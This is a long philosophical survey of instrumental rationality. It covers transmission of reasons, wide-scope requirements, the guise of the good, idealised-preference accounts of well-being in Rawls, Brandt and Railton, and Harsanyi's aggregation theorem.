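Adaptation isn't always a mistake. A singer who loses her voice may come to love teaching, and she may be right that teaching is worth loving. It can be hard to tell, even in one's own case, whether one has learned that something is worth wanting or only adjusted to what is available. In the interview, Millgram says he went into philosophy to establish lasting results, realised that nobody does, and found that solving problems and dismantling other people's solutions was worthwhile anyway. This may be a good example of practical induction, but he may also have come to value this work because lasting results were out of reach.

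### Telling learning from training

One proposed test of a learned value is that it would survive fuller information. The slot machine player might lose interest if she really took in the odds, and a widow might stop accepting her condition if she saw how other women lived. The test is useful, and Richard Brandt built a theory of rational desire on a version of it. But an addict may know every relevant fact and still want the drug. Dewey also thought information could never be complete, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* raises the further question of whether surviving the test is all that makes a desire rational, or whether the test detects desires that are rational for some other reason. In the first case, an addict's craving could qualify simply because it persists. In the second, we still need to know what the other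 reason is.

Elster proposed a related test that uses experience instead of facts. Suppose someone prefers the country while living there, moves to the city, and comes to prefer the city. If she moves back and her old preference returns, she was only adapting to where she lived. If she still prefers the city, she probably learned something from having tried both. But a preference can also persist for bad reasons, as an addict's often does after years without the drug. The test is also hard to apply to the people whose preferences we most suspect of being adaptive, because they have usually never had the chance to live any other way.

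We could also ask whether the object's merits explain the want. Dewey thought that reflection turns a mere liking into a liking for a reason, like a connoisseur's. Michelle can say what she values about reviving trees. But people are good at inventing reasons, and the boy in the slave-owning family can explain his actions by appealing to justice. It is more revealing to imagine changing only the reward. If Michelle's boss had praised her for throwing trees away, would she have come to love that instead? If so, her enthusiasm is explained by the praise rather than the trees. This is hard to find out about oneself, and it doesn't show which features of an object are merits. The slot machine really is exciting, for example, but someone has to judge whether that kind of excitement is worth having.

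Learning should also leave a person able to notice mistakes. Railton points out that "learning" is a success term, since nobody can learn something false. The rat in the maze shows how a failed expectation can lead to a correction. The rats that Adams overtrained made no such correction and kept pressing a lever for food they now disliked. A person who has learned to value her work should be able to notice if it stops being worthwhile. But disappointment depends on what she expected. Someone who expects very little from life is rarely disappointed, and an enthusiast may blame every bad day on bad luck.

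Railton's account of moral learning adds checks that don't depend on the learner's feelings. He lists features that rival moral theories share, such as being impartial, consistent, independent of special authority and concerned with harm and benefit. The slave-owning boy's attitudes aren't impartial, however much he enjoys acting on them. But someone who doesn't yet care about impartiality would need a reason to apply that check, and Railton's list describes the moral point of view without proving that everyone should adopt it.

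In the interview, Millgram recommends an easier way to find mistakes, which is to try parts of what you want before committing to the whole. Suppose the smuggler's pilot took the job for the money and has come to love the night passages. He could take a legal cargo through the same channel in the dark. If he enjoys it just as much, he has learned that piloting at night is worth doing, and his pleasure was never evidence for delivering weapons.

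## Whether taking the means to one's ends is good in itself

The smuggler's pilot might find out that he never cared about the weapons, but some people want the harm itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start one, and presses it. It uses the case to show how much being coherent can differ from doing what one has reason to do. The madman is rational in the sense that his desire, intention and belief fit together perfectly, and he would be less coherent if he held back.

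Does he have any reason to press the button? On a desire-based theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires, so he ought to press it. On a value-based theory, what people have reason to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing, so he presumably has no reason to start the war. The second answer is much easier to believe, but it leaves unexplained why a madman who kept his aim, knew about the button and never got round to pressing it would also seem irrational, however glad we were that he hadn't.

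### How reasons pass from ends to means

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines Annabel, who cares about nothing but her career and has a two-year-old to feed. She has a reason to feed the child, and Raz thinks it would make no sense to deny that she has a reason to buy food. Since feeding the child isn't one of her ends, her reason to buy food can't come from her ends. It comes from her reason to feed the child. Philosophers call this transmission, and the most natural principle for it is:

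If you ought to do E, and M is a necessary means to E, then you ought to do M.

This doesn't imply that the madman ought to press the button, because he ought not to start the war in the first place.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the standard counterexample in 1986. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so it seems he ought to decline. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that if Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do. To avoid this conflict, we can say he ought to accept, since only his laziness stops him from writing. This is a fair answer to Procrastinate, but an editor who expects him not to write the review should still ask someone else.

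A weaker principle concerns reasons that other considerations may outweigh:

If you have some reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to E, then you have some reason to do M.

Suppose a college can change its policies only by a unanimous vote, and one old don blocks every improvement. If killing him is the only way to improve the policies, the weaker principle implies that there is a reason to kill him. The first principle avoids this problem, because nobody ought to improve a policy by killing someone. Defenders of the weaker principle can say that the reason exists, and that mentioning it sounds wrong only because the reasons against killing him are overwhelming.

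Principles about sufficient means are less plausible. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying would be enough to get you there, but it doesn't follow that you ought to fly if the ticket costs more than the job pays. Sometimes we have no reason at all to take a means to an end. Suppose a doctor is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve her pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. Giving the second drug would help to cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, however easy that would be.

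Ryan Millsap pointed out that the weak principles for necessary and sufficient means together give everyone a reason to do anything. Suppose I have a reason to water the plants. I can't water them without doing at least one of these: watering the plants or burning down the house. If doing at least one of them counts as a necessary means, I have a reason to do at least one of them. Burning down the house would be sufficient for that, so I have a reason to burn it down. The obvious reply is to deny that everything an act logically implies is a means to it.

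Raz's own, more careful principle is that when nothing defeats our reason to do something, we have reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans that would make it possible. A reason to be in Oxford is therefore a reason to take the train or the bus, but not to buy tickets for both. The reason for a plan can be weaker than the reason for the end, because the plan may have drawbacks of its own.

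### Intending something doesn't make it worth doing

Transmission doesn't explain what is wrong with the madman who never gets round to pressing the button, since he had no reason to press it. An alternative is to start from what people intend. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, considers the simplest version, that if you intend E and believe M is necessary for E, you ought to do M. But then a student who intends to pass a class, and believes she can pass only by cheating, ought to cheat. Philosophers call this problem *bootstrapping*, because under this principle people could create obligations just by making up their minds. Raz thinks that deciding to kill an innocent person doesn't give a man even a weak reason to buy poison.

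Intentions do change our reasons in ordinary ways. If I decide to see one of two equally good films and buy a ticket, I then have a better reason to see that one. If I intend to water the garden this afternoon, I have less reason to hang the washing out there. But these reasons come from what the intention leads to, such as my having a ticket or the washing getting wet, so the madman's decision to start a war doesn't make the war any better.

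Way also describes two cases that are hard to explain by transmission. Someone who could equally well go to the beach or the mountains chooses the beach, then does nothing to get there. A man decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife, then does nothing about it. Both seem irrational, although the first person didn't have to go to the beach and the second ought to drop the idea. Perhaps choosing between equally good options can itself give someone a reason to pursue the one they chose. That would explain the first case, but if every decision supplies a small reason, the man also has a small reason to pursue the affair.

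### Narrow and wide scope

Many philosophers, including John Broome, think the bootstrapping problem comes from putting the "ought" in the wrong place. Compare two versions of the requirement:

Narrow scope: If you intend E and believe you must intend M to achieve E, then you ought to intend M.

Wide scope: You ought to [intend M, if you intend E and believe you must intend M to achieve E].

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he sets out to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope version, he ought to intend the killing. On the wide-scope version, he ought only to avoid having this intention and belief without intending the killing, and he can do that by giving up his intention to stay in power. Similarly, the idle madman violates the wide-scope requirement but can satisfy it by giving up on the war.

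Both versions mention what the agent must *intend* because people needn't intend everything that reaching an end involves. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that it will hurt without intending the pain. And a new student who intends to earn a doctorate doesn't yet have to intend to file the final paperwork, as long as she trusts herself to do it when the time comes. A person is incoherent only if she fails to intend something she believes she must intend now, which may not happen often.

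The wide-scope version has the drawback of treating every way of resolving incoherence alike. Suppose a smoker intends to quit and believes that he must stop buying cigarettes. He could satisfy the requirement by talking himself out of that belief, but this seems worse than not buying them. Kieran Setiya raised another problem. If the student can give up neither her intention to pass nor her belief that she has to cheat, she can satisfy the requirement only by cheating, so it seems to follow that she ought to cheat.

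Raz argues that the wide-scope version doesn't avoid bootstrapping. If I have a reason either to give up my end or to take the means, then by taking the means I do what I have reason to do. So I have a reason to take the means, and the murderer has a reason to buy poison. Raz assumes that a reason to do one of two things is a reason to do each of them. But suppose I have a reason to post a letter. Many people would infer that I have a reason to post it or burn it, since posting it is one way of doing that. By Raz's assumption, I would then have a reason to burn it.

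Raz accepts that he has to reject the inference from "post it" to "post it or burn it". A defender of wide scope can instead accept that inference and reject Raz's assumption. This seems at least as reasonable, because a reason to avoid a combination of attitudes need not be a reason to give up any particular one of them.

### Does coherence have any authority?

Raz doesn't think we have a reason to be coherent as such. He imagines a woman who has decided to buy a car, knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and says she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz explains it as a malfunction in her ability to respond to the reasons she sees, comparable to dithering or pig-headedness. The ability is worth having because it usually helps people do what they have reason to do, but using it isn't always valuable, just as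 good eyesight isn't valuable when a murderer uses it to aim.

Raz also denies that failing to take the means is a special kind of failure. The blog post *Instrumental Rationality* (2007) quotes his example of a teacher who believes he ought to care about how well he teaches, but doesn't. Even if he did care, and believed that detailed comments on his students' essays were essential, he might still fail to write any. Raz sees the same weakness in failing to adopt an end and in failing to pursue it.

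Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that taking the means is part of functioning well as an agent, but thinks the instrumental principle has more force than a standard of good functioning. People who notice that they have been incoherent feel they have to change something, whereas falling short of such a standard only means that they have functioned poorly.

Niko Kolodny tried to explain this feeling in 2005 without giving coherence any authority. On his account, people who notice that they are incoherent already believe that they have reason to change some particular attitude, and the pressure they feel comes from that belief. But suppose a woman knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, and instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she thinks is the only way to carry out the plan. She has gone against her own view of what she ought to do, yet she seems to have got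 one thing right by intending the means to her end. *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* also argues that Kolodny's account fails.

Kolodny's challenge is harder to answer than his explanation is. If we ought to be coherent, there should be some reason why. Even if coherent people generally choose better, that doesn't show we have a reason to be coherent in every case, because we may have a reason to be disposed to do something without having a reason to do it every time. The generalization is also doubtful, since people can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude. A father who intends to feed his child but can't be bothered to go to the shop becomes coherent if he gives up on feeding the child.

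Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing reason. Michael Bratman holds that we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that each incoherent set of intentions is a failure to do so. Way points out that someone who intends an end but not the means wastes effort by continuing to monitor his progress. John Brunero argues that an incoherent agent must either have a false belief about the means or fail to achieve what she intends. These suggestions explain why incoherence is usually bad for someone with decent aims. But it is better if the madman wastes his effort and fails. Bratman could say that the madman still governs himself badly, but he would then have to explain why self-government is worth having when a person uses it to start a war.

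*Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* argues that philosophers who treat reasons as basic, so that nothing more fundamental explains them, should accept that some of these basic reasons are reasons to be rational. This position is possible, but it doesn't help us decide whether the idle madman has such a reason. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Bastian proposed an imperfect duty to be coherent. Philosophers usually call a duty imperfect when it leaves some choice about when and how to fulfil it, as the duty to give to charity does. Such a duty would not have to cover every occasion, which is what the other proposals have most trouble doing.

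### Korsgaard's argument from willing

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends. If having an end were only a fact about what someone wants or is about to do, nothing would follow about what they ought to do. She therefore treats willing an end as making a law for oneself, which one breaks by failing to take the means. On her view, someone who wills an end must think that it is good in some sense and that there is a reason to pursue it.

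A Humean can accept part of this. Way explains that a desire-based theory is compatible with transmission, since its defenders can say that wanting something for its own sake gives a person a reason to pursue it. The reason for the means then comes from a reason for the end, as Korsgaard thinks it must, but the reason for the end comes from a desire. A Humean who treats rationality as coherence can instead rely on the wide-scope requirement, which doesn't require any particular end. But this "ought" would not itself depend on desire, which is again a difficulty for the Humean.

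Korsgaard's account of willing is also open to doubt. The would-be adulterer may see nothing good about the affair, not even that it would be fun, and still be irrational if he does nothing to pursue it. Even if willing an end requires regarding it as good, the madman can meet this requirement by regarding nuclear war as good. Korsgaard thinks willing also commits us to the moral law, but Wallace (2001) calls this approach "extremely ambitious".

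*Practical Nihilism* describes another side of Korsgaard's argument. She holds that any argument that could persuade someone who recognises no practical reasons to accept instrumental ones would also justify accepting duties that don't depend on our ends. Likewise, any objection that instrumentalists make to such duties also counts against instrumental reasons. So nobody can stop at instrumentalism. This favours Korsgaard only if having no practical reasons is not an option, and *Practical Nihilism* argues that it may be. Part of its evidence is that for centuries doctors cared a great deal about curing people but hardly ever checked whether their treatments worked. But those doctors may have had an excellent reason to check, even though they rarely did.

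James Dreier thinks the special place of instrumental rationality supports the Humeans. He compares someone who never takes the means to her ends with the tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument and accepts that the conclusion follows, but won't draw it. Giving him more premises doesn't help. Similarly, it won't help to give her the further end of being instrumentally rational, because she won't take the means to that either. Dreier concludes that nobody can have reasons without accepting instrumental rationality, and that all ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because even if we need a certain ability to respond to any reason, that doesn't settle what the reasons are.

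### Quinn on shameful ends

Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about radios being on. Quinn thought this urge gives him no reason to turn them on, because a mere disposition to do something can't make doing it sensible. Humeans can reply that such an urge isn't a real desire. Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, starts from things that are "dear to our hearts" and says that whether we accept instrumentalism depends on how much we build into the notion of an end. This is a good answer to the radio case, but it doesn't deal with the madman, because a nuclear war could be very dear to his heart.

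Quinn's other argument is about the authority of rationality. We usually treat "That would be irrational" as a serious criticism, and many people think it settles what to do. Quinn asked why rationality should have this authority if it doesn't depend on how shameful a person's ends are, since an efficient torturer would then be just as rational as an efficient surgeon. He concluded that practical reason must assess ends as well as means.

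Humeans can answer that rationality is only one merit among many, and that the torturer's fault is cruelty. *Rational Powers in Action I* makes a similar distinction. Its example is a man intent on putting up a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his back garden. On its account, this may be stupid or even irrational, but a theory of *instrumental* rationality is concerned only with whether he does it coherently and efficiently. The Humean answer is consistent, but someone who gives it can no longer assume that we settle what to do by finding out what is rational.

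### Cleverness and practical wisdom

The madman has what Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, calls cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set oneself. He thinks cleverness is praiseworthy if the target is noble but mere villainy if the target is bad, and that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character. A bad person may calculate correctly and get what he set out to get, yet do himself great harm, and Aristotle doesn't call that good deliberation.

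Humeans can point out that Aristotle also says virtue makes the target right, while practical wisdom makes the steps towards it right. This sounds like Hume's view that character supplies the ends and reason finds the means. On that reading, practical wisdom is just cleverness in someone with good desires, and a person can be wicked without reasoning badly.

But people also have to work out what an end amounts to. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who wants to respect a friend's privacy and so decides to knock and wait for an answer. Doing this is what respecting the friend's privacy consists in here, not a way of causing respect later. If practical wisdom includes reasoning of this kind, a clever person who doesn't understand privacy can't take the end from someone else and work out only the means.

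### Sylvan's case against instrumental rationality

Sylvan goes much further and argues that instrumental rationality is not a basic part of rationality. When I build a toy house for fun, laying each block is part of building it, whereas going to the park to fly a kite only puts me in a position to fly it. He thinks people rarely treat their own actions purely as means, and that when they do, as in factory work done only for the pay, they become alienated from what they are doing. He contrasts eating each bite of a sandwich as part of enjoying the sandwich with eating each bite as a means to finishing it.

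Another of his arguments assumes that being rational always makes an attitude at least a little better. A cup of coffee, good or bad, is no better for having come from a reliable machine. He argues that an intention likewise gains no value of its own from being a means to something, so being a means can't be what makes it rational. The madman's intention to press the button is indeed no better for serving his aim. But we could instead conclude that rationality doesn't always make an attitude better, and that the madman is rational in a way that has no value.

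Sylvan would replace means and ends with acting for the sake of values, such as equality or truth. A person might intend to treat others as democratic equals for the sake of equality, and then do what that involves. On this view, a skilled worker who sees no point in what he is doing is not practically rational. But Sylvan suspects that moral requirements don't follow from his account, and he leaves open whether it excludes any particular values, so a madman who acts for the sake of destruction might still count as practically rational.

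Sylvan's account also has to deal with Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel. The man intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He is equally irrational whether we call going through the window a means of escaping, a part of it, or a precondition for it. Sylvan can criticise the man too, because he accepts that rationality has a structure connecting large aims with small steps. But his account then keeps much of what philosophers wanted from the instrumental principle, under a different name.

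### The guise of the good

Korsgaard and Sylvan both think that rational agents see some value in what they pursue. An old and more general thesis, the *guise of the good*, is that people see whatever they intend as good in some way. Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of it in *Intention* (1957). If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we ask what he wants it for. If he insists that it isn't useful or pleasant and that nothing else about it appeals to him, we no longer understand what he means by wanting it. Raz similarly thinks that having an end involves believing that it is worth having, at least other things being equal. The would-be adulterer can therefore think that the affair would be exciting and also that he shouldn't have it.

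Michael Stocker attacked the guise of the good in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He pointed out that a depressed person may see clearly how much good she could do and have no desire to do it. So seeing something as good isn't enough to make us want it, but the guise of the good doesn't imply otherwise. His cases of people who are furious, jealous or humiliated are more damaging, because such people often want to hurt someone, and what attracts them is the harm itself. Sometimes they do see revenge as satisfying or deserved, as a defender can say. But often revenge satisfies people only because they already wanted to cause harm, so the satisfaction can't explain the desire.

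In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), David Velleman uses the example of Satan, who says in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Evil, be thou my good." Defenders of the thesis take Satan to see something good in evil, such as the freedom of defying God. Velleman objects that this turns him into a misguided idealist, when he is supposed to want evil because it is bad.

Velleman also explains how such a desire is possible. When we believe something, we are trying to get the truth right, but we can also assume something for the sake of argument without trying to do so. Similarly, he thinks, we can treat something as a goal without trying to judge correctly whether it is worth achieving. Defenders of the thesis could reply that to see something as good is only to find it attractive. Satan would then fit the thesis, but so would anyone who wants anything, and the thesis would no longer connect action with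 goodness.

Even if Anscombe is right, the thesis connects action only with what *seems* good to the agent, and that may not be good, just as what someone believes may not be true. The madman may think that war would purify the world, and the boy in the slave-owning family thinks that returning runaways is just. Both satisfy the guise of the good as fully as a nurse does. The thesis would give us a way to argue with them, because someone who pursues a thing as good can be wrong about it and may care that he is wrong. Proving to Velleman's Satan that the war would be a catastrophe would only make him want it more, because he never mistook it for something good.

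## Defining the good as what a rational agent would prefer

The guise of the good connects action only with what seems good to the agent. Many philosophers and economists have tried to make this connection firmer by reversing the order of explanation. They define what is good for a person as what she prefers, or would prefer if she were rational and well informed.

In the simplest version, a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. This explains how chess can be good for one person and fishing for another. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls defenders of such views subjectivists. He stresses that they think a thing is good for someone *because* she wants it, not just that her wants are a reliable sign of what is good for her.

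What people want often differs from what would benefit them. One of Sobel's examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Another is someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Loeb (1995) adds a thirsty man who wants to drink from a glass and doesn't know that it contains poison.

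The poison case is easy, because the man really wants water and there is none in the glass. The marriage case is harder, because the woman may want the marriage for itself. Fully satisfying her preference could still leave her worse off.

Some preferences also seem to have nothing to do with the person's own good. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger, hoping that the stranger recovers, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, that hardly benefits Parfit. Most theorists therefore count only some of a person's preferences, though Sobel admits that it has proved difficult to say which.

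### Rawls's rational plan

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) starts with ordinary examples. A good watch has the features it is rational to want in a watch, and a good doctor has the skills it is rational for patients to want in a doctor. Rawls calls this account *goodness as rationality* and means it to be morally neutral. We can call someone a good assassin without approving of assassination, and a smuggler's pilot can be a good pilot from the smuggler's point of view.

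He then applies it to whole lives. A person's good is what her rational plan of life determines, and a plan has to meet two conditions to be hers. First, it must be consistent with certain principles of rational choice. For example, she should take effective means to her aims, prefer the plan with the better chance of success, and prefer a plan that achieves everything another does and more. These principles often don't settle which plan she should choose. If she is choosing between a career at sea and one in teaching, neither may achieve everything the other would.

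The second condition narrows the remaining plans to the one she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts, made no errors in reasoning, and had fully imagined what it would be like to carry out each plan. Rawls adapted this condition from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

Rawls doesn't expect anyone to deliberate like this. He thinks it is rational to stop deliberating when a better plan would not be worth the extra effort. Someone who does her best with the information she has is following a *subjectively* rational plan, and she has nothing to reproach herself for if it turns out badly. But her real good depends on the *objectively* rational plan, the one she would have chosen with full information. So even on a theory that defines the good in terms of rationality, a person can choose rationally and fail to achieve her own good.

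Rawls also says that a rational person doesn't care less about a future benefit merely because it is in the future. This requires more than coherence, since someone who always values next year at half as much as this year can have preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Rawls replies that such a person doesn't see herself as one individual who lasts through time. But that is a view about what she should care about, which the theory was supposed to derive from her preferences.

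### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), relies on learning. A desire is rational if it would survive what Brandt called *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Nobody may influence her with praise, threats, or claims about what is valuable.

Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him as a boy. If he repeatedly pictured how friendly most dogs are, his aversion would probably fade, so it is irrational. A student may want to be a doctor only because his parents beamed whenever he mentioned it. That desire is also irrational if it would fade once he had pictured the actual work often enough. Rawls acknowledges Brandt's influence on his remarks about desires that come from accidental associations or early deprivation. He adds that a desire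 with an unfortunate origin may still fit well into a rational plan, and is then rational.

Brandt's test can also remove desires that have nothing wrong with them. Someone who vividly pictured, at every meal, what was going on in the other guests' stomachs might stop wanting to eat with friends. Brandt can't easily dismiss these facts as irrelevant, because he counts a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants. The test measures how exposure to facts affects desires, and that exposure can change a desire without revealing any mistake in it.

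### Railton's adviser

A fully informed person would want different things from an ignorant one. She would have no use for a map, for instance, but a map could still be good for someone who is lost. Railton therefore asks what a fully informed version of you would want *you* to want in your actual situation.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so it would make him feel worse. An idealised Lonnie, who knew everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasoned without error, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he does not want them.

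David Enoch asked in 2005 why subjectivists should idealise preferences. We put a new battery in a watch because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to fix it. Likewise, Enoch argued, correcting preferences makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good that they should match.

Sobel replies with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. We would have her clear her palate between flavours and make sure that she hadn't just brushed her teeth. We would do this so that she responds to the ice cream rather than the toothpaste, not because one flavour is best independently of her liking. Similarly, information about a marriage or a career lets someone's preferences respond to what that marriage or career is actually like.

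This is a convincing reason to tell people what their options are like. It less clearly justifies the other corrections, such as Rawls's ban on caring less about the future. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways to idealise a person, including giving her full information, removing her biases, and having representatives of different perspectives argue until they reach a result. If these procedures lead to different preferences, we can't tell from Sobel's reply which ones determine her good.

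### Can one mind know every life?

Rosati (1995) calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They seem to provide a standard for comparing very different lives, even if nobody can use it when making a choice. The standard works only if the advisor knows what each life is like. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single advisor could know this.

People can't fully understand some experiences from descriptions alone, so the adviser might instead live every possible life in turn and remember them all. But by the hundredth life, she can't find out what it is like to fall in love for the first time, or to live in a remote village without knowing any other way of life. She could avoid this problem by forgetting each life before starting the next and getting all the memories back at the end. She may then remember judging the monk's life best while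 she was a monk and the soldier's life best while she was a soldier, and she still has to decide which judgement to accept.

Rosati's version of the objection is about personality, and contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness (reviewed in Norlin 1995). Choosing either life would make you a different sort of person, whereas eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change which flavours you like. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled character of her own on which to base a preference.

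Norlin doesn't think Rosati has proved that such an adviser is impossible. In the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires the adviser never to make a mistake, and reports Stephen Campbell's reply that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. That reply would work if the adviser were measuring something independent of her preferences, but subjectivists say that her preferences *make* one life better than another, so there is nothing for her to be roughly right about. They would do better to say that when equally well-informed advisers would disagree about two lives, neither life is better for the person.

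Full information may also change what the adviser cares about. Rosati gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To know how much this hurts them, her adviser needs empathy, which the person herself may lack. The adviser might then want her to be gentler, but it isn't obvious why the adviser's preference should matter to her. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

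Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals as part of her motivation. If the blunt friend would like to be considerate, the advice appeals to something she already cares about. This reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

Another solution is to give the adviser less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) goes further and defends a theory that doesn't idealise desires at all. With less idealisation, a person is more likely to recognise the adviser's preferences as her own, but more mistakes go uncorrected. The woman in Sobel's example could then be back with her high-school sweetheart, and a person who had adapted to a bad life might never learn enough to object to it.

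### Counting blades of grass

Even a perfectly informed person might want something that seems worthless. Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and lawns. He is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation, perhaps that he counts grass to avoid people. But if he really enjoys nothing else, and nothing can change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good.

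Rawls expects such people to be very rare because of his Aristotelian Principle, which says that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts well will usually prefer chess. If this is true, most people's rational plans will contain the kinds of things we already think are worth doing.

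It is hard to deny that counting grass is the best life available to this man. But suppose a harmless drug would let him enjoy friendship and music as well. Many people would say that taking it would be good for him. Rawls seems able to agree, since his principles favour a plan that achieves more aims. However, one objection he considers is that a person misses nothing by never acquiring a desire. He replies partly that people want to develop wider interests, as the Aristotelian Principle implies, but the grass counter doesn't. If the man knows everything about friendship and still has no wish to want it, Rawls can give him little other reason to take the drug.

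The madman of the previous section is a worse case of the same difficulty. If he would still want a nuclear war after imagining every burn and every death, then starting one may be part of his good. Rawls would reply that this doesn't make it right. He thinks the concept of rationality can't by itself explain what is right, and he derives principles of justice separately.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

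The economist John Harsanyi thought that rational preferences could take us much further towards morality if we took everybody's into account. In 1955, he proved a theorem about a group of people and a ranking of lotteries on behalf of society as a whole, which we can think of as the ranking of a moral observer. It has three conditions:

- each person's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms;
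- society's preferences satisfy them too;
- if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + constant

Suppose that Ann uses the north channel of a harbour and Bill uses the south channel. The harbour board can dredge one channel, both or neither. Each of them gets a utility of 1 if their own channel is dredged and 0 if it isn't, and doesn't care about the other channel. Let the board's utility be 0 for dredging neither, a for dredging only the north channel, and b for dredging only the south. Now consider two lotteries that depend on the toss of a coin:

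| | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Bill's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | North only | South only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second lottery | Both | Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ann and Bill are both indifferent, so the board must be too:

0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5 × W(both) + 0.5 × 0

W(both) = a + b

The board therefore has to add the utilities. Suppose it could also compromise by dredging both channels to half the depth, and that Ann and Bill each consider this exactly as good as a 60% chance of having their own channel fully dredged. They are then indifferent between the compromise and a lottery with a 60% chance of both channels being fully dredged and a 40% chance of neither. The board must be indifferent as well, so its utility for the compromise is 0.6(a + b). If it thinks dredging the north channel alone is just as good as dredging the south alone, we can set both a and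 b to 1. The compromise then has a utility of 1.2 and dredging one channel has a utility of 1, so the board should choose the compromise.

The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal or even positive, so a board that hated Ann could give her a negative weight. Theorists usually rule out negative weights with the stronger condition that society must prefer one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The weights can still be unequal, because Ann's utilities and Bill's have no common unit. Harsanyi also took everyone's preferences as fixed, so different preferences could lead to different weights. Mongin (1994) proved a similar theorem for rules that must cover every possible set of individual utilities.

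The conditions are more controversial than they look. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the second lottery, because it always treats Ann and Bill alike, whereas the first always leaves one of them with nothing. Yet neither Ann nor Bill prefers the second. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the axioms to society. If a and b are equal, the board is indifferent between tossing a coin for the dredger and giving it to Ann, but the coin toss seems fairer. As with Allais's lotteries, a defender of the axioms can include the unfairness in the description of the outcome, but then has to decide which kinds of unfairness matter.

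Harsanyi's second argument replaces society with one rational agent, who has an equal chance of being Ann or Bill and doesn't know which she will be. If their utilities are comparable, dredging one channel gives her an expected utility of 0.5 and the compromise gives her 0.6, so she also chooses the compromise. Rawls used a similar device, but thought that people choosing principles of justice in such ignorance should make the worst position as good as possible. If the compromise had a utility of only 0.3 to each person, Harsanyi's agent would dredge one channel, whereas someone who followed Rawls's rule here would still choose the compromise. In both cases, the agent's ignorance makes her impartial. If she knew she was Ann, she could rationally choose the north channel.

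### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Utilitarians want to maximise the sum of people's welfare, and Harsanyi thought his theorem showed that they were right. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in the theorem represent preferences over gambles and need not measure amounts of welfare. John Weymark later formalised the objection.

In the harbour case, suppose that welfare is the square of utility:

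| What happens to Ann's channel | Utility u | Welfare w = u² |
|---|---|---|
| Not dredged | 0 | 0 |
| Dredged to half the depth | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Fully dredged | 1 | 1 |

Ann is indifferent between the compromise and a 60% chance of full dredging. If u measures her welfare, she is indifferent because the compromise gives her 60% of the full benefit. If w measures it, the compromise gives her only 36% of the benefit, and she values it as highly as she does because she is cautious about risking her welfare. In that case, she maximises the expected square root of w. The square root of w is u, so she makes the same choices among gambles either way, and nobody could tell which scale is right by watching her choose.

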